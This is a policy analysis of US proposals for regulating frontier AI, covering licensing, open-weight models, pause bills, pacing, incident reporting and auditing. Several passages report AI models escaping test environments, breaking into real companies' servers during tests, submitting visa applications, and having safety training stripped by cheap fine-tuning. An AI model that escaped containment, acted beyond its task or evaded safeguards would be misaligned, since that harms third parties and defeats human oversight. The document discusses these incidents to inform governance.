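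A good reply to this is that nuclear licensing began before the measurements existed. The government licensed the first commercial reactors in the 1950s, but the first full study of the probability of reactor accidents came out in 1975. In the meantime, regulators required wide safety margins, containment buildings and distance from cities. An AI regulator could likewise make precautions a condition of a licence. Testers can check whether they can steal the weights, whether a model in a closed environment can reach the internet, and how many hours an expert needs to get past its refusals. Such a licence would have some value, but it would certify only that the developer had taken certain precautions, and the public might easily take it to mean that the model was safe.

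AI models also become outdated much faster than nuclear reactors. The operators of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012. That wait is tolerable for reactors that will run for decades. If a four-year review of ChatGPT's original model had begun on the day OpenAI released it, few people would still have wanted to use the model when the review ended in November 2026.

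### Whether licensing is feasible

Kapoor and Narayanan argued against licensing in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (June 2023), three months before the framework appeared. They treated it as a policy of non-proliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous technology in a few trusted hands. They expected this to fail because the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling fast. If an ability cost $100 million to train in 2023 and the price fell by two-thirds each year, it would cost about $3.7 million in 2026 and about $140,000 in 2029, when a regulator would have to watch a very large number of buyers. They also thought licensing would make society less safe by concentrating use on a few models, so that one weakness would affect everybody.

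The argument about cost is right for any fixed level of ability. It is a weaker objection to licensing only the most capable models, which remain very expensive, because the purpose of such a licence could be to gain time. If the first models that can break into hospital networks stay under control for two years, hospitals have two years to repair their software. Whether the delay justifies a licensing system depends on whether anyone uses it to make such repairs.

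In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. They argued that such rules may fail to fix the harms that prompted them, or may serve one public goal at the expense of another. They also doubted that the government had the staff to run a licensing system, or that experts agreed on standards for "trustworthy" AI that an official could apply.

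The framework's condition on "data governance" could mean deleting research on pathogens from the training data, protecting personal information or paying authors. A company that protects privacy by collecting less personal information may not know its users' race, and then cannot check whether its model treats them equally. An official deciding on a licence would have to choose between these aims without guidance from the framework.

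Supporters of licensing saw the same gap. The director of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, had told a House committee that a new agency might be needed to license AI software. In response to the framework, CSET said that the government first had to define safety, responsibility and harm. These objections are almost decisive against a licence that covers everything from bias to bioweapons, but most of them would not apply to a licence that covered only one hazard, such as the ability to hack.

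### Why an established company might want a licence

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Licensing is especially open to capture because a licence keeps competitors out. If each new model needed a six-month review, an established developer could go on selling the model it already had a licence for. A start-up with nothing to sell and costs of $10 million a month would spend $60 million waiting. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process.

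Some of the evidence about OpenAI fits this reading. Altman has tended to support permission systems until they were close to being adopted, and then to oppose them. He asked for licences in May 2023, when his company was ahead and free models were beginning to spread. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Axios reported that by July 2026 he favoured an American-led international body that would certify companies and countries.

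Other evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted a licence mainly to shut out rivals. Altman's 2023 proposal exempted small companies and open-source projects below the threshold, and OpenAI was then the company most likely to cross it. OpenAI also campaigned against requiring approval two years later, which would be unlikely if shutting out rivals had been its main aim. The whole record better fits the simpler explanation that Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* offered at the time, which is that a company that expects regulation does well to look welcoming and help shape it.

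Altman's motives matter less than the design of the licence. Whether established companies had supported or opposed it, a licence with a low threshold and no deadline for decisions would protect them, while one with a high threshold, published criteria and a deadline would do little for them.

### Open-weight models

A company can withdraw a model in minutes if it runs the model only on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone who downloads the file can run it offline and pass on copies, and the developer has no list of who has it.

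The developer's safeguards are easy to remove as well. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) took Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and retrained it until it mostly stopped refusing, using one graphics chip and less than $200. Revoking such a model's licence would stop future versions and official downloads, but every existing copy would still work.

A regulator therefore has to get a licence to publish weights right the first time, which argues for a stricter test than for a hosted model. It also means that any licensing system falls hardest on open developers. Researchers and start-ups depend on open weights to study and adapt models without asking a large company. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that the companies warning Washington about powerful open models would gain from restrictions on them. Anthropic replied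 that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026), while asking for action against companies that distil its models on an industrial scale.

The greatest weakness of an American licensing requirement is that it would not bind foreign developers. In December 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers. The requirement could stop an American company from publishing a comparable model, but anyone in the United States could still download the Chinese ones. Congress could forbid American firms to host or use those models, but that would inconvenience law-abiding businesses far more than criminals.

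### Licences and free speech

Quartz wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how licensing would fit with the First Amendment, which protects computer code as speech. If code is speech, requiring a licence to publish it looks like a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get permission before publishing. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to laws that punish publication afterwards, because a censor can stop the public from ever seeing the material.

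The best precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, to get an export licence before posting the source code of an encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of three federal appeal judges ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, no firm deadline and too little review by a court. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could, so the decision is influential but not binding. In 2001 another appeal court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program for copying DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

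A model's weights are further from ordinary speech than Bernstein's program was, because nobody can learn an idea by reading them. Training a model, or selling access to one, looks more like running a business than like publishing. The free-speech objection is therefore weak against a licence to train, moderate against a licence to offer a chatbot, and strongest against a licence to publish weights. That is awkward for regulators, because a mistake over published weights would be the most serious. A statute could improve its chances in court by using narrow technical criteria, setting a short deadline for decisions and letting a refused applicant appeal to a judge at once, none of which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework included.

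### The six-month pause and the proposed ban

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers and independent experts would use the time to agree on safety protocols. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

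No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. The letter contained no measure of "more powerful" and no way to verify compliance. Any company that paused voluntarily would also have lost ground to rivals that continued, which made the proposal another example of the prisoner's dilemma.

Even if everyone had obeyed it, a six-month pause might have delayed progress by less than six months. Companies would have kept buying chips and improving their methods, and as soon as the pause ended they could have begun training models as large as those they would have been training by then anyway. Halting research and chip orders too would have prevented this sudden jump in model size, but it would have required a far more intrusive system of inspection.

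In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Amodei, argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. He said models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about the laboratory work. But the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to give governments time, and Congress had still passed no broad law more than three years later, so another six months seems unlikely to have made the difference.

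The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who announced a bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Senator Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it later that month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, sets out a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new Cabinet-level agency had started work and written rules for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

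Officials enforcing a ban need not decide how safe a system must be, but they still have to identify which systems are banned. The summary's first definition of superintelligence is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. If it is with an average person, models already on sale may qualify, and Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", an ability that no one can test by letting a model attempt it.

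The length of the pause depends on how quickly the executive branch sets up the agency and writes the rules. This gives a president who dislikes the law an incentive to end the pause sooner by quickly setting up a weak agency.

Support for the bill was uncertain from the start. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) took the announcement as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy, whatever happened to the bill. According to Reason, Casar in November named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover AI that builds better AI, which is an activity an inspector could look for.

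### Licensing after 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley later moved away from the word "licence". Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations take part in a federal testing programme. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a developer that deployed such a model without taking part would owe $1 million for every day it operated. Because the fine is for failing to take part, the bill works more as compulsory testing than as a licence that depends on the test results. The fine would not deter the largest companies, since a full year of it comes to $365 million and Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026.

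The Trump administration explicitly rejected licensing. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. He signed a narrower version on 2 June (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, quotes a section of the order stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

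That sentence limits only what officials may do under the order, and they had other powers. Besides the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which then came out in stages. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Mythos returned on a limited basis once the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Requiring a company to satisfy an official before it may sell its product is very similar to requiring a licence, but with no published criteria, deadline or appeal.

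The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that some executives thought the improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed and now wanted a formal framework. A large developer may therefore ask for rules simply because it wants to know what will be required of it, which is another reason to be cautious about calling every such request regulatory capture.

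### Pacing

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. Seven weeks later, a week after the Hugging Face break-in became news, employees of companies building frontier models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from these companies and including Amodei.

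The letter's signatories asked for less than those of the 2023 letter had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories left open when to use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified level of ability come into existence in a given country. No government can do that without knowing what its developers are training, and in 2026 no government reliably knew this.

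Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI was now helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with China. He acknowledged that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging". Antitrust law is one obstacle, since it restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products.

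*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation. It rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable and lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The principles would let government block a training run as well as a release. Amodei had considered capping the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but now prefers to stop models that reach a set level of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes a technology newsletter, thinks two of the principles together come close to "a license to train".

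A licence requires the developer to wait for the agency's approval, whereas Amodei's plan lets the developer carry on until the agency objects. This avoids a long queue for approval, but an agency that is short of staff or slow to notice problems lets everything through.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would let a developer go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | The end of the pause, after at least six months |
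| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Work without a licence, at a stage left open | Registration and four safety programmes |
| Risk evaluation bill, September 2025 | Deploying a model above 10^26 operations untested | Taking part in federal testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Nothing for superintelligence; for the rest, a working agency with rules |
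| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Training runs or releases that an agency blocks | No permission needed unless the agency intervenes |

The speed limit, the newest part, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation takes 90 days to build, a 60-day wait reduces the number of generations in a year from about four to between two and three. The limit matters more as AI speeds up the work. If a generation took only a day or two, a company could build hundreds in a year without the wait, but only about six with a 60-day wait. A developer could partly offset the wait by improving each generation more. Somebody would also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

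Anthropic has adopted its own wait of 14 days, which would still allow about 25 very fast generations in a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and 60 to investors and competition. The gap shows that even a company that favours slowing down will go only so far alone. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which answers the old question of what anyone would do with the extra time. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but with no waiting period and no role for government, according to Parekh.

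### Sacks's charge of capture

David Sacks has argued against these proposals more persistently than anyone else in Trump's circle. While he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In August 2026 he called an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would mean long waits for approval and give China an advantage. He also described Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

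Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, agreed with him on the general point, noting that San Francisco's restaurant regulations probably favour big chains a little, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is somewhat weak, because competing in frontier AI can cost a billion dollars, far more than opening a restaurant, and losing one competitor matters more in an industry with only five or six serious ones.

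Sacks had a stronger case in October, when he objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, that much computing cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise, so a threshold that low also needs a revenue or spending condition.

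Sacks has a financial interest as an investor in technology companies, and he offers little as an alternative. He told CBS News in September that it was up to developers to make their technology safe, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers. The November plan also seems poorly suited to entrenching Anthropic, since an agency with power to block training would start with the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Regulatory capture is more likely to come later, when the agency has to hire people who understand frontier models and most of them have worked for the companies it regulates.

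## Testing, audits and incident reports

Disclosure rules require a developer to test its models, share the results and report accidents, but let it proceed without permission. They are meant to give regulators information about what developers are training, which even an agency with the power to stop a training run needs. The federal government has tried several versions since 2023, most of them voluntary.

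A hypothetical example makes the versions easier to compare. A large developer starts training a model on 1 January and lets its own staff use it from 1 April. On 10 May a copy of the model gets out of a closed test environment and reaches the internet, and the developer shuts the copy down the same day. On 1 July the developer releases the model to the public.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

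On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, made the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as the ability to copy themselves or to help people hack or build biological weapons. They also promised to share information about dangerous abilities with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and publish a report on each significant new model. Finally, they agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated content, research social harms, and work on problems such as disease.

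Under these promises, the developer of the invented model would choose some outside testers before 1 July and publish a report when it released the model. It would not have to notify anyone on 1 January. The promise to share information might cover the escape of 10 May, but it had no deadline and did not specify which official should receive the report. The government could do little with the information, although the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception. The promises about models applied only to those more powerful than the ones already available in July 2023, so they did not cover GPT-4.

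Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little above half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security would also score zero if it had published nothing about it. The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders could not tell how secure the weights were, but they don't reliably show that the weights were easy to steal.

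Companies could also interpret the promises to suit themselves, since a company that promised a report with every significant release could still decide which releases were significant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no safety report on it until the middle of April. It regarded the March version as experimental.

A different problem is that careful lawyers will let companies promise less when promises are easier to enforce. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* sensibly advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these matched what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

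The 2023 signatories said they intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations have come into force, so the commitments have not expired.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of October 2023 made some of the promises mandatory. Companies that were training a model above the compute threshold, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how they were protecting it. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they guarded them, and the results of their safety tests. The tests were to cover risks including biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

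The department began with surveys. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to notify it every quarter of any covered training they were doing or planned to do within six months. Officials would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

Under that rule, the department would have heard about the invented model in the second half of the previous year, before training began. No other federal scheme since 2023 would have given such early notice of a particular model. But the department might not have learned of the 10 May escape until the quarterly answers arrived, possibly after the release on 1 July. Officials could have asked more questions, but the order did not let them delay the release or demand changes.

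The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One section allows the government to demand information from businesses, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

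Republican state attorneys general and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity were among those who objected. Critics argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in an emergency, and that Biden's executive order used it to supervise the safety of a commercial product. They also distinguished an occasional survey from a duty to report every quarter indefinitely. Supporters replied that a model able to help design weapons or break into networks plainly matters to national defence, and that the order only asked for information. The supporters had the better case for a survey, but their case for the permanent rule was weaker because the Act contains nothing resembling a standing system of safety reports.

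Trump revoked the order before any court had settled the dispute, and the proposed rule never took effect. According to CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Answering a quarterly questionnaire costs very little compared with a training run of $70 million or more, so the objection makes more sense as a fear of what officials might do next with the answers.

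### CAISI's testing agreements

Voluntary testing continued after the revocation. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute's staff give models tasks in fields such as hacking and biology, try to get past the models' safeguards, and tell the developer what they find. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their results.

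The work continued after the institute became CAISI. On 6 May 2026, NIST, its parent agency, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. CIO Dive reported that NIST later took the announcement down without explanation.

CAISI might receive the invented model in early June and send the developer its findings before the release. It could not require the developer to provide the model, or delay the release if the findings were bad. Such an agreement would also not require the developer to report the escape.

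Making the tests compulsory would have limited benefits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework with mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block deployment, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The paper concludes that the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Two proposals from June 2026 would put a testing centre into statute. One is a draft summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, and the other is a text from the House Science Committee (2026).

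### The June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The draft he had declined to sign on 21 May allowed a review of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of his advisers considered too long. The signed version allows up to 30 days. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration had reportedly also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

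If the invented model's developer plans to give it to a few trusted partners, such as banks and power companies, on 15 June, security agencies could have it as early as 16 May. The 30 days is a maximum, so giving the agencies access only two days before the partners would also satisfy the order. The developer could also refuse to take part without violating the order.

Early access is useful mainly for defence. Agencies can use the model to look for flaws in their own networks, and the order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The PHP episode in October suggests that 30 days may not be enough, since it took months to protect the largest web hosts from flaws in one piece of software. The draft's 90 days would have been more realistic for this purpose.

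Some supporters of the order wanted stronger measures. Hawley told Roll Call that he would make reporting and monitoring mandatory, as his bill with Blumenthal would. Brad Carson, who heads ARI, also asked Congress to write the voluntary reviews into law.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's break-ins, the White House again sought promises from AI companies. In September 2026, Trump and several AI chief executives signed an accord on superintelligence, which he called "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, according to a report linked in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had all joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon also run many of the data centres where other developers train their models, so they would be well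 placed to notice a problem.

In October 2026, Trump formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until around 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

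The task force's most practical project is a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build it. According to Stan, the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate fixes.

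This system is meant for events like the 10 May escape, but the task force has not settled how soon the developer would have to report, how much it would have to disclose, or what would happen if it did not report. The task force also has no statutory penalty for late reporting. The administration has other ways to apply pressure, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's models in June. These may make companies more reluctant to report, because a developer that calls the government the day after an escape cannot know whether it will get help or an order to withdraw its product.

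American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty if they report within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to report near misses without excusing a developer that caused serious harm.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would replace invitations with deadlines. Assuming that the developer is in the bill's top tier, the text before the U.S. House of Representatives would apply to the invented model as follows:

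- **Before 1 January:** The developer registers with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It publishes a safety framework, which explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, protects its weights, responds to incidents and decides whether to use or release a model. It then has to follow the framework.
- **From 1 April:** Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it sends the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own staff's use of the model.
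- **By 13 May:** It reports the escape, because loss of control is a "critical safety incident". The limit is 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If somebody's life is in immediate danger, it must alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.
- **By 1 July:** It publishes a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outsiders' involvement.
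- **At least every six months:** An independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence, reports to the Under Secretary and the developer on whether the precautions are adequate. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the assessor has another seven to judge the answer.

California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incident reports, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The shorter federal limit is reasonable because a company can correct its first report later, and other organisations may need the warning at once. If the federal bill had been in force and had covered OpenAI's research models, the company would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by about 23 July, three days after it made the connection. It might have had to report in early June if what one of its teams noticed in late May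 counted as enough facts.

The bill does not define loss of control. A model that escapes and ignores a shutdown command clearly qualifies. Anthropic's models, however, broke into real companies while following instructions to attack a fictional one, and its lawyers could argue that the company had lost control of the test environment rather than the model. The time limit begins only when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic found its break-ins by reviewing old test records, and a developer that never looked would have nothing to report. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models.

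The yearly audits in the middle and top tiers would check whether developers had followed their own frameworks. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this is an easier test than the licensed assessor's, which judges whether the precautions are good enough. A developer that had promised little could pass easily, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

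The assessor would have to apply a difficult standard, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to kill a million people, which is 100 expected deaths. Federal agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they judge safety rules, so the expected harm is about $1.3 billion and the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $130 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to tell those two cases apart. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson also objects that the developer would make this calculation first and has a strong incentive to release the model.

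Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could get a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

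No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. This would give companies more protection than they had against the improvised controls of June 2026, though an administration could still use other powers if it gave a different reason.

The emergency power would rarely apply. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in caused far less harm than that, so to use the power, the secretary would have had to show that something much worse was about to happen.

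Several groups viewed the bill more favorably after its sponsors revised the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, called the new version "the best proposal (so far)", as quoted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

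### Corrective orders and the SAFE AI Act

The bill's July text did not clearly require a developer to carry out an assessor's recommendations. If the assessor found that the developer guarded its model's weights poorly, the developer would have to describe what it intended to do. The commerce secretary could not step in until the risk was both catastrophic and imminent, and by then someone might already have stolen the weights.

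Trahan's November 2026 revision adds corrective orders, which could fill this gap by letting officials require repairs while there is still time to make them. She released a summary of it on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The orders' value will depend on what officials must prove to issue one and whether it takes effect while the developer appeals. If the standard is as high as for an emergency order, the change will achieve little.

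On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, as well as civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and were still asking experts for comments when they published the outline.

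The two proposals are similar on disclosure and emergencies and differ mainly on state law. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

| Scheme | What the developer hands over | To whom | When | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | A report on the model | The public | At release | Very little |
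| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Training plans, security measures, test results | Commerce Department | Every quarter under the proposed rule, starting before training | Ask further questions |
| CAISI agreements | Access to the model | CAISI | Before and after release | Test it and advise the developer |
| June 2026 order | Access to the model, if the developer chooses | Security agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Test it and prepare defences |
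| Super Intelligence Force | Warnings of incidents | The task force | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Framework, model report, incident reports, audits | Commerce Department, and the public in part | From before training, with a 72-hour limit for incidents | Fine, sue, or suspend a model in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Framework, incident reports, results of outside checks | Federal government | To be settled in the bill | Fine, or stop a model in an emergency |

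### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories received a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements.

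Under the ordinary system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the experimental group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. Smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than a safety framework, so an AI auditor who wanted to be lenient could do so more easily.

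The FRONTIER Act bars the compliance auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. Licensed assessors must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and can lose their licences if a model they approved turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. But the developer would still choose the assessor and could replace a strict one. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, an assessor with two of them as clients could lose half its income by upsetting one. The bill also shields licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits, which removes another reason to be strict.

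The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defended private assessors as more agile than a federal regulator. They can probably pay better salaries too. Carson, however, expected the market for assessments to take years to set up, and the Institute for Security and Technology thought that with only about five frontier developers, a government service could be faster and more independent.

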